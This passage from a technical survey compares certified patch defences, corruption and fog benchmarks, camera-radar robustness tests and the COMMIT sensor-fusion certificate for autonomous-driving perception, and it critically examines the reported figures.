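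The standard certificate covers a single square patch. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. For a single 1% patch, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle instead of a square. The RP2 attack puts several stickers on a stop sign, so a one-patch certificate would not cover it unless the certified patch were large enough to contain all the stickers.

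### Defences that only raise an alarm

Minority Reports (2020) uses one round of masks. If all the masked copies get the same label, it returns that label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. Its certificate only requires the network to classify the image correctly under each single mask. During an attack, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label. The copies therefore cannot all get the same wrong label, so the defence either returns the correct label or raises an alarm.

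Detecting a patch attack is easier to certify than always classifying the image correctly. The PatchCleanser paper reports that Minority Reports, a detection defence, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but at a setting that lowered clean accuracy. When Minority Reports and PatchCleanser both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified roughly 60% of images.

Triggering alarms may be enough for an attacker. A sticker that changes the label in a few masked copies can trigger an alarm in every frame, leaving the car without a usable reading of the sign. A human driver could take over, but a car without one has to stop, slow down or continue without the reading. One sticker can block a road if the car stops, and the defence has no effect if the designers make the car ignore repeated alarms.

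The VehicleSec survey found that, as of December 2022, three papers had reported flawed clean-accuracy figures because they did not count false alarms on unaltered images as errors.

### Accuracy against computation

The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch of 2% of the image. The running times come from the PatchCleanser team's tests.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
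|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet (small receptive fields) | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| BagCert (small receptive fields) | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
| PatchGuard (small receptive fields) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

BagCert, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard are fast because they run the network once and limit the receptive fields inside it. The survey estimates that the best defences lose only about 1% of clean accuracy but need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network. For PatchCleanser, the figure is about 40 times, according to the survey team's slides. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds, in which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 20 frames. Using fewer masks cuts the time, but each mask has to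 be larger and hides more of the image, so certified accuracy drops in the fast setting.

*PatchCURE* (2023) reduces this computation by applying the masks to features inside the network instead of to the image. The early layers, which have small receptive fields, run once, and only the later layers run again for each mask. In tests on ImageNet by Zhou and colleagues, it had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4% against a 32-pixel patch.

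*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for the 2% patch, using a single round of masks. The masks cover every possible patch position k times, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the labels disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if no class does.

The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule returns the right label. For example, if seven copies get the correct label and all the others get the same wrong one, no class appears exactly six times, so the wrong majority wins. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports, which suggests that it measures what an alarm-only defence could certify.

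The method may not save computation either. By the paper's formula, 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, more than PatchCleanser's 666 mask pairs.

### Images that already carry a patch

Like the rotation certificates of TSS, PatchCleanser's certificate starts from an unaltered image. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking defences cannot certify an image that already contains a patch if the patch has changed the undefended network's label. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the received image's label, so the certification check fails. Vote-margin certificates do not have this problem, because a large enough lead in votes on the received image guarantees that the original image would get the same label.

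MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, extends masking to this case by using up to four masks at once. It certifies a patched image if, for some first mask, the label stays the same under every choice of three further masks. The table gives results on ImageNet. Its last column is the share of test images certified both when clean and after any allowed patch.

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified when clean | Certified when clean or patched |
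|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (0.5% of the image) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels (2% of the image) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

In a test with real attacks using 16-pixel patches, MRCert correctly certified 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended network, and PatchCURE certified none. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours, or about 2.4 seconds each. The guarantee assumes that the scene contains at most one patch.

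### Masks over traffic signs

Traffic signs are harder to certify than general photographs, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, while a dog is usually recognisable with part of it covered. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 German traffic signs from GTSRB, with a patch covering 2.4% of the crop. For a small network trained normally, the error rate was about 3% with masks near the border and 50 to 59% with the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified.

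Their remedy is to train the network on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks near the centre.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The comparison probably overstates the gain because its baseline networks were trained normally, while the original PatchCleanser, like the new training, uses partly covered images. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on natural photographs by changing how it covers the training images. The new training also teaches the network to rely on cues away from the centre of the sign. Some of those cues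 may be specific to the dataset, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign look the same once their digits are hidden.

Saxena and colleagues also measured 85.7% accuracy for the mask-trained ResNet-50 under an actual attack. The attack targeted the undefended network rather than the complete defence, so the certified 60.0% is more reliable.

### Hidden objects

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to networks that assign several labels to one image. Several labels suit a street scene better than one, but they do not locate anything. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first certified patch defence for object detectors, and it addresses hiding attacks only. It uses a patch-robust classifier to look for evidence of objects, and raises an alarm if the ordinary detector's boxes do not account for it.

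*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returns detections instead of raising an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side of the image and then the other, and runs an ordinary detector on the visible side. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defence does not need to know the patch's size or shape.

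The 120 masked images produce many boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker removes one of these only if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker could use this step to remove correct boxes, so the proof has to bound the lost coverage. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels and the detector finds 6,000 of them in a half without the patch. Any box that causes this one to be removed must cover at least 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600 pixels, or 36% of the object. The defence then merges the remaining boxes, which can only increase the coverage.

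The ObjectSeeker paper tests both defences with the detector YOLOR on two collections of everyday photographs, MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. The patch covered 1% of the image. The table gives average precision on clean images and certified recall for three patch positions.

| Dataset and defence | Clean precision | Recall, patch far away | Recall, patch close by | Recall, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
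| VOC, none | 94.3% | none | none | none |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, none | 70.3% | none | none | none |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images, and it does not certify an object's class. ObjectSeeker does, but in these results a box counts if it has the right class and touches any part of the object. Even a box around the entire image would qualify, so a planner would have a guarantee that a pedestrian is present but not of where. A stricter version, which requires an IoU above 0.5 and works only for patches far from the object, certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects.

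Neither certificate covers appearing attacks, such as posters that networks misclassify as signs. ObjectSeeker may make these attacks easier, because a false object detected in only one masked image can end up in the output. Speed is less of an obstacle, because the masked images are independent and can be processed in parallel. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker processed a VOC image in 40 milliseconds.

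### Street pixels

In 2022, Yatsura and colleagues published the first certified patch defence for semantic segmentation. One version of their method recovers labels by combining predictions from partly hidden copies of the image, as in de-randomized smoothing. The other uses masking and only raises an alarm. Segmentation is harder than classification here because the network has to label every pixel, including those hidden in a given copy. The VehicleSec survey rates the method low on both clean performance and robustness, and high on the computation it needs. The alarm version is one of the three whose clean results left out false alarms.

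### A sticker at 50 metres and at 10 metres

A patch size given as a percentage means little without the image it refers to. In a camera with frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a slightly narrower view than in the earlier example, an object of width w at distance d spans 2,000 × w/d pixels. The table shows how this applies at different distances to a sign 75 centimetres wide with a square sticker half its width.

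| Distance | Sign width | Sticker width | Share of the frame | Share of the cropped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 30 px | 15 px | 0.01% | 25% |
| 20 m | 75 px | 37.5 px | 0.07% | 25% |
| 10 m | 150 px | 75 px | 0.27% | 25% |
| 5 m | 300 px | 150 px | 1.09% | 25% |

A patch can fill more of the full camera frame as the vehicle approaches, according to the survey. If the classifier receives a tight crop of the sign instead, the patch covers 25% of its input at every distance.

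A 2% certificate on the crop covers stickers up to √0.02 × 75, or 10.6 centimetres wide, far smaller than this one. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image to 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image. Accuracy on signs would probably be much lower, because on a 32-pixel crop with six mask positions per axis, the masks would have to be 18 pixels wide, and the central ones would hide most of the symbol. The vote-margin defence in the example above cannot certify this sticker, because the sticker could affect 130 of the 224 votes.

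On the full frame, by contrast, a 2% limit allows a patch 204 pixels wide, which corresponds to 1 metre at a distance of 10 metres and 5.1 metres at 50 metres. A patch that size could cover the whole sign, so no defence could guarantee that the sign would be detected. The same problem lowers the ObjectSeeker results, because 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the 1% patch.

A better limit would give the sticker's size in centimetres, or relative to the sign, and convert it to pixels for each distance. ObjectSeeker could use such a limit without changing how it runs, because only its certification step needs the patch size. But on this frame its vertical lines, of which there are 30, would be 62 pixels apart and its horizontal lines 35 pixels apart, so a sign 30 pixels wide can fit between them. Every masked image then shows either the whole sign with its sticker or no sign. Certifying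 the sign at 50 metres would require more lines, and each extra line adds two runs of the detector.

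## Measured performance in fog, rain, snow and sensor faults

Researchers mostly study the effects of weather and camera faults by measurement rather than proof. They degrade the images in a test set, or collect pictures in bad weather, and report the remaining accuracy.

### From ImageNet-C to street scenes

The usual test design dates from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 altered versions. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a network performs on unfamiliar ones.

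Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 kinds of corruption. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. It made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures, so it lost a good part of its lead on corrupted ones.

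In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same corruptions to three detection datasets, including Cityscapes-C, which consists of street scenes. Their main score is average precision, averaged over all corruptions and severities, which they also report as a share of the clean score. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on MS-COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where average precision fell from 36.4% to 12.2%. They note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

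The size of a corruption, measured by how much it changed the pixels, was a poor predictor of how much it reduced detection performance. Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel but leave local shapes intact, and detectors still performed fairly well under them. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, is a much smaller change on average but reduced performance drastically. A norm such as ℓ2 therefore ranks the severity of these conditions badly, which is a separate problem from the small radii that methods can certify.

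### How fog depends on distance

The standard fog model, Koschmieder's law, treats each pixel as a mixture of the object's colour and light scattered by the fog:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the object's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the scattered light, and d is the distance in metres. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. At 100 metres, t is about 0.37 if β is 0.01 per metre and about 0.14 if β is 0.02 per metre.

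Fog shrinks the difference between two colours at the same distance to t times its value in clear air. If the white letters on a sign have a clear-air value of 0.9 and their background has 0.2, they differ by 179 grey levels.

| Distance | t at β = 0.01 | Difference left | t at β = 0.02 | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.90 | 161 levels | 0.82 | 146 levels |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 108 levels | 0.37 | 66 levels |
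| 100 m | 0.37 | 66 levels | 0.14 | 24 levels |

Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, or about 3/β. These two fogs have visibilities of about 300 and 150 metres, so neither is especially thick. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulates fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. In the densest fog, the letters of a sign 50 metres away would differ from their background by only 9 levels.

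A fog overlay that ignores distance makes near objects too foggy and far objects too clear. If it uses t = 0.61 everywhere, which is right for 50 metres at β = 0.01, the sign at 100 metres keeps 108 levels of contrast instead of 66, and a pedestrian 10 metres away looks much foggier than in reality. The picture's average darkness and contrast may still be about right, but the test is too easy for distant objects, which are the hardest to detect.

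ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud pattern, without using distance. This is understandable for ordinary photographs, which have no depth map, but the pattern is a poor substitute for fog on a road. Simulations that use distance depend on the quality of the depth map. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, point out that methods based on lidar depth often leave the far background entirely clear because it lies beyond the sensor's range. Their method, Clear2Fog, estimates depth from the camera image instead, and corrects the blue and green tints that earlier simulations gave to fog. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its pictures to those of an established method 93% of the time.

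### Training on fog, or removing it

FogDrive contains 666 simulated driving scenes, each in clear air and in all three fogs, with vehicles in the same positions so that remedies can be compared on identical traffic. Panwar and colleagues found that a detector trained directly on foggy images did better than one that received images cleaned by a dehazing network. Training on a mixture of fog densities also beat training on one density. Standard measures of image quality predicted poorly whether dehazing would help the detector. FogDrive labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so its results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists.

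Dehazing also gives an attacker another network to target. Frants and Again (2025), in *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, show that small perturbations can make networks for removing rain, snow and haze fail to remove them or badly alter the scene. They propose a cleaning stage in front of these networks and attribute part of its resistance to a step that blocks gradients, a kind of protection that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken.

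Mohamed and Huang also found that detectors trained on mixed fog densities with 75% of the data did about as well as detectors trained on a single density with all of it. The gain on real fog was much smaller. A detector trained on simulated fog and then fine-tuned on real fog with the usual settings retained patterns from the simulation that lowered its accuracy on real images. A learning rate ten times higher reduced this problem, and the best average precision was then 1.17 percentage points above that from training on real fog alone.

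### Simulated and real weather

Real foggy images are scarce, and researchers can't choose how dense the fog is. ACDC, a street dataset from 2021, has 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, each with a matching view in clear conditions. About 1,000 of them show fog, but its density wasn't measured, so a drop in accuracy on ACDC can't be matched to a value of β. Foggy Driving has only 101 images. Seeing Through Fog is larger, with recordings from about 10,000 kilometres of driving.

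Michaelis and colleagues measured the same type of detector in simulated fog and in real weather. The simulated images came from Foggy Cityscapes, which applies the distance formula to Cityscapes, and the real ones from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. The last column gives results for training with added copies of the images repainted in the style of random paintings, which pushes a network to rely on shape rather than texture.

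| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.005 | 30.2% | 32.2% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.01 | 25.1% | 29.9% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.02 | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| BDD100K, clear weather | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| BDD100K, real daylight | 30.0% | 30.0% |
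| BDD100K, real night | 21.5% | 22.5% |

Repainting recovered more than 40% of the loss in the densest fog, although the training images contained no fog. It also helped in every kind of real weather, but by one point or less. The team takes this as evidence that robustness to simulated corruption carries over to real corruption. The improvement does carry over, but it is smaller in real weather.

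Rain appears almost harmless here because many of the pictures labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. A benchmark of real weather can therefore be easier than a simulated one, and its average depends on how much severe weather the collectors encountered.

### Six cameras, lost frames and bad exposure

Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) built RoboBEV, a benchmark for such systems, in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They applied eight corruptions at three severities to nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded by a car with six cameras, and tested 33 perception models. In the "camera crash" test, two, four or five of the cameras go dark. In the "lost frame" test, each frame goes missing with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

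The score is the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy in finding objects with accuracy in estimating their position, size, direction and speed. The table gives the score on unaltered images, then the share of it that remains under each corruption.

| Condition | DETR3D | BEVFormer | SOLOFusion | BEVerse (tiny version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered score | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
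| Camera crash | 68% | 61% | 71% | 68% |
| Lost frames | 62% | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| Too bright | 95% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Too dark | 66% | 49% | 49% | 13% |
| Reduced colour precision | 75% | 68% | 75% | 56% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 83% | 60% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Average | 71% | 60% | 65% | 49% |

Detectors that scored better on clean images generally scored better on corrupted ones too, but the order reversed in snow, where DETR3D had the highest score of these four, about 0.19, despite having the lowest clean score. The average doesn't show how detectors perform in the worst conditions. BEVerse kept nearly half of its score on average but was almost useless in the dark. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

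Fog lowers scores surprisingly little in this table. By comparison, Faster R-CNN kept only 51% of its score in the densest fog of Foggy Cityscapes. The comparison is rough because the detectors and scoring metrics differ, but part of the gap is probably because RoboBEV sets its fog by thickness and smoothness and doesn't account for distance.

Adding the benchmark's own corruptions to the training images raised BEVFormer's score in snow from 0.19 to 0.38 and under motion blur from 0.27 to 0.40. Xie and colleagues warn against doing this for a benchmark entry, since the detector would then be tested on corruptions it was trained on. With lost frames, the score rose only from 0.302 to 0.307. More training data can't replace missing images, so the detector needs another way to fill the gap, such as memory of earlier frames.

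Training with simulated corruptions also raised scores in real darkness and rain. The detector FCOS3D, trained only on daytime images, scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding simulated corruptions to its training raised the night score to 0.125, a relative gain of 46% but still less than a third of the daytime score. For a detector trained on dry roads, adding the corruptions to training raised the score in real rain from 0.320 to 0.330.

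Some of the tested systems combine cameras with lidar. One of them, BEVFusion, scored 0.714 with both sensors, 0.680 with the camera images blanked out and 0.679 with images that were too dark, so the dark images were no more useful than blank ones. Losing the lidar everywhere except in front of the car did far more damage, cutting average precision by 89%. The 2026 paper *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* describes a remedy for this kind of dependence, which is to train the network with the lidar missing a quarter of the time and the cameras missing another quarter.

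### Glare, dirt and other camera faults

Most public datasets for bad conditions focus on weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) presents a catalogue that also covers faults in hardware, calibration and software, and combinations of faults. It comes with 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The examples show what the faults look like but don't include detector scores.

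The routines add faults in bursts of consecutive frames, which improves on dropping frames at random. With random dropping at RoboBEV's mildest setting, a camera would lose ten frames in a row only about once in 59,000 tries. A loose cable or a crashed image processor could easily cause a gap that long, and a tracker that handles isolated missing frames might then lose the object.

*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) reports that accuracy on traffic signs and lights fell by 35% when glare saturated the image and by 45% with motion blur, defocus or distortion from row-by-row readout. Natural obstructions, such as graffiti, branches and dirt covering more than 20% of the lens, caused errors on 31.2% of objects, nearly as many as adversarial patches, which caused errors on 34.7%.

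Faults often occur together, and it is unclear how their effects combine. Joshi and colleagues report that rain, fog and darkness together lowered average precision by 37.2%, which they describe as more than the sum of the separate losses. But the preprint, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), gives the same 37.2% for rain and darkness without fog, and the separate losses it reports, 18.5% and 22.1%, add up to slightly more than that.

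### Camera and radar under attack

Radar works in fog and darkness, so designers often pair it with a camera. Radar's wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is far larger than a fog droplet. Panwar and colleagues found in simulations that adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density, but they deliberately left the radar signal unaltered by the fog.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether radar also protects a system when someone disturbs one of the two sensors. Of the five systems they tested, RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances. The eight camera perturbations were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations gave wrong distances,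 added false points or removed real ones. All tests used recorded nuScenes data and disturbed one sensor at a time.

The table gives the change from each system's undisturbed result, measured in average precision for the two detectors, where a fall is bad, and in average distance error for the other three, where a rise is bad.

| System | Weakest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
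|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (better of two versions) | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

The 251% rise in distance error under weak blur applies only to Cam&mmWave, but all five camera-radar systems are more vulnerable to camera faults than to radar faults. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of radar data. The networks rely on the camera for most of the scene and discard radar points that do not match it. This protects them from false radar points, but it also prevents correct ones from compensating when the camera fails. BEVFusion depends more on lidar than on its camera because lidar gives it a much denser picture.

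Blur and missing radar points have no common scale, so the size of the asymmetry depends on the strengths chosen for each. The undisturbed scores also differ between the camera and radar tests (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN), so only relative changes are comparable.

The team disturbed only the front camera, and under nearly every strong perturbation both detectors levelled off at about three quarters of their clean score. If the scores include objects seen by the other five cameras, the front view may have contributed almost nothing at that level, and the 25% loss may understate how badly the detectors failed on the disturbed images.

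The study did not optimise its perturbations against any of the systems, so although it calls them attacks, they are closer to a corruption benchmark. An attacker who searched for the worst disturbance could probably do more damage at the same strength.

### Two views and a vote over time

Joshi and colleagues also tested a defence for signs and lights that uses two forward cameras, with 50-degree and 25-degree views. It reduces colour precision, applies a median filter and runs a YOLOv8 detector on each view. For every frame, it keeps the view with the lower detection uncertainty. It then takes a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast ones.

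The team tested it on 100 one-second sequences with natural and digital perturbations. The defence raised average precision from 70.2% to 79.8% and lowered the attack success rate, the share of objects missed or mislabelled, from 37.4% to 18.2%. The 2025 preprint attributes the largest single gain, 2.9 points, to the vote over time. It also gives average precision by driving condition:

| Condition | Ordinary detector | With the defence |
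|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| City streets | 62.1% | 81.2% |
| Night | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 48.6% | 72.8% |

The ordinary detector's overall score of 70.2% is hard to reconcile with its results by condition, because it scored far lower in three of the four. Elsewhere, the journal version gives 70.2% as the score on clean images. The defence's exact gain is therefore uncertain, though it did better than the ordinary detector in every condition.

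An attacker who knew the defence succeeded on 26.4% of objects, compared with 42.1% for the same attack without the defence. Rain, fog and darkness together still pushed average precision below 50%. The vote could also delay the car's recognition of a light turning red by 167 to 233 milliseconds, or 2 to 3 metres of travel at 50 km/h. The perturbations lasted 2.8 seconds on average, much longer than the voting window. If glare hides a sign in all seven frames, the same mistake will probably occur in each, and the vote will not correct it.

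A validation test compared the simulated perturbations with photographs of printed signs under 15 real arrangements of rain, glare, dirt and obstruction. The error rate was 28.7% in the photographs and 31.2% in the simulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The similar error rates are encouraging, but such a small test would probably not detect a real difference of this size. The test also left out snow, night, moving vehicles and the reflective material of real road signs.

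### Average scores and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions according to how often they occur. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives all 15 corruption types, including fog, equal weight because nobody knows the true frequencies, which would also differ between places such as Norway and Texas. A certificate for fog instead requires the answer to be correct for every value of the fog parameter in a range, however rare the worst value may be.

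On Foggy Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN scores 24.7% on average over three fog densities and 18.7% in the densest fog. If an object counted only when the detector found it at all three densities, the score could not exceed 18.7%. It would probably be lower, because the detector may miss some objects in thinner fog that it finds in dense fog. A certificate would also have to cover every density between the three tested.

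The fog formula shows how far the existing certificates reach. In a tight crop of a sign, every pixel is at nearly the same distance, so t is the same throughout and the formula becomes

I = t × (J + A(1 − t)/t).

This is a change in contrast and brightness of the kind TSS certifies. If A is 0.8, fog in front of a sign stays within the ±40% limits for both up to a distance of about 40 metres at β = 0.01 and 20 metres at β = 0.02. The certificate does not cover fog across a whole street scene, because t varies from pixel to pixel. The certified ℓ2 radius of 0.34 is far too small to cover fog. Even if everything in a mid-grey scene were only 10 metres away, the thinner fog would change a street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels by about 72 in ℓ2 distance, or 210 times that radius.

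A certificate covers only the conditions its formula describes. The fog model uses one density and one colour of scattered light, so it leaves out drifting banks of fog, the glow around headlights and water on the lens. Real datasets contain all of these, at strengths that nobody chose or measured.

None of the detectors and fusion systems scored in these benchmarks has a certificate, so the results do not show whether certified protection carries over to bad weather. In their ImageNet-C work, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an uncertified adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still made a classifier's answers considerably steadier under everyday changes such as small shifts and slight blur. This suggests that a defence can help in ordinary conditions even if it fails against an attacker, so good performance in bad weather is not evidence that it would withstand an attack.

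## Simulation and on-vehicle tests

Most of the results so far come from stored images, where a wrong output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on each output, so an error changes where the car goes and what its camera records next. Some tests in driving simulators use the simulator only to produce images and lidar scans, so they are not closed-loop.

### A certificate for camera and lidar together

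*COMMIT* (AAAI 2025) certifies detectors against changes in the scene rather than in the image. The vehicle ahead can be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, or its distance can vary between 10 and 15 metres. Camera and lidar both record these changes, so the certificate has to cover the image and the lidar points together.

The method extends median smoothing to two sensors. COMMIT adds noise with standard deviation σₓ to the image and separate noise with standard deviation σₚ to the lidar coordinates, because colours and distances have different scales. It then splits the 60-degree range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and produces an image and a lidar scan for each step. Let Mₓ be the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the nearest sampled image, and Mₚ the same for lidar. The two combine into

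k = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

At each sampled angle, the method finds the detector's confidence at percentile Φ(−k) of the noisy copies. The lowest of these 600 values is a lower limit on the median confidence at every angle in the range. If both standard deviations are 0.25, Mₓ is 0.20 and Mₚ is 0.15, then k is 1 and Φ(−1) is about 16%. In that case, if at least 84% of the copies at every sampled angle have a confidence above 0.8, the median stays above 0.8 across the whole range.

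Seven numbers describe the box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. The same argument gives a range for each. COMMIT then calculates a lower limit on the IoU by dividing the smallest volume that the predicted and true boxes could share by the largest volume they could cover together. To find the smallest shared volume, it draws a single outline on the ground around all the positions the box could take, and subtracts any part of the outline outside the true vehicle from the smallest possible box. The limit is cautious because no single box could stick out in every direction at once.

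The team tested four detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance. The scenes varied in location, the colour of the car ahead, and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels, with one vehicle to detect. All four detectors found it in every scene before any change. In the table, "detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8 and "located" means an IoU of at least 0.5. The attack tried 6,000 angles on each smoothed detector and kept the worst result.

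| Detector | Sensors | Detected under attack | Detected, certified | Located under attack | Located, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 80.65% | 75.81% | 3.23% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 54.84% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Camera and lidar | 50.00% | 50.00% | 98.39% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and lidar | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

FocalsConv is guaranteed to report a vehicle at every angle up to 30 degrees, but in every scene it puts the box in the wrong place at some angle. The attack found this failure too, so the 0% is not the result of a loose bound. CLOCs is the only detector with a certified location over the full range. Its two certified figures correspond to 31 and 33 of the 62 scenes, so between 2 and 31 scenes could have both guarantees. At an IoU of 0.5, the box for a 4.5-metre car can still be 1.5 metres too far forward or back.

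Combining sensors did not always help. For rotations up to 20 degrees, SECOND had 100% certified location and CLOCs had 69.35%. However, an appendix gives SECOND 0% on 15 scenes even at 10 degrees, so its location results are doubtful. SECOND's 0% for certified detection rises to 62.90% if the confidence threshold is 0.5. When the distance varied from 10 to 15 metres, FocalsConv fell to 0% certified detection, while CLOCs had 61.29% for detection and 48.39% for location.

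### An assumption about the gaps between angles

The limits Mₓ and Mₚ must also hold between the sampled angles. For rotated pictures, TSS proves such a limit from the formula for rotation. A simulated scene has no usable formula, so COMMIT assumes that within a small enough step, no two images differ by more than the images at the two ends of the step, and that the same is true of lidar scans. COMMIT acknowledges that this "fine partition assumption" is hard to prove and supports it with measurements.

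The measurements are limited. The team picked random pairs of angles within intervals of 0.06 degrees, at six locations in the simulated town, and found that the distance between the ends of the interval was always larger than the distance between the pair. But the certificate uses steps of 0.1 degrees, which are wider than the intervals tested. The plots also cover only images. Lidar seems more likely to break the assumption, because a beam that grazes the corner of a car might hit the car only in the middle of a step and hit a wall 20 metres behind it at both ends. One recorded point would then jump by 80 times the standard deviation of the noise.

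The attack used steps ten times finer than the certificate's and never pushed a detector below its certified figure. This is reassuring, but certificates are meant to replace this kind of evidence. The percentages are therefore proofs only if the assumption is true.

COMMIT needs 600 versions of each scene and 600,000 detector runs to reach an overall confidence of 95%. A car on the road has only one version of the scene, so the method can compare detectors before deployment but cannot certify a detector's output on a moving car. No car braked or steered in response to the detections in these tests.

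### From a perception bound to a speed limit

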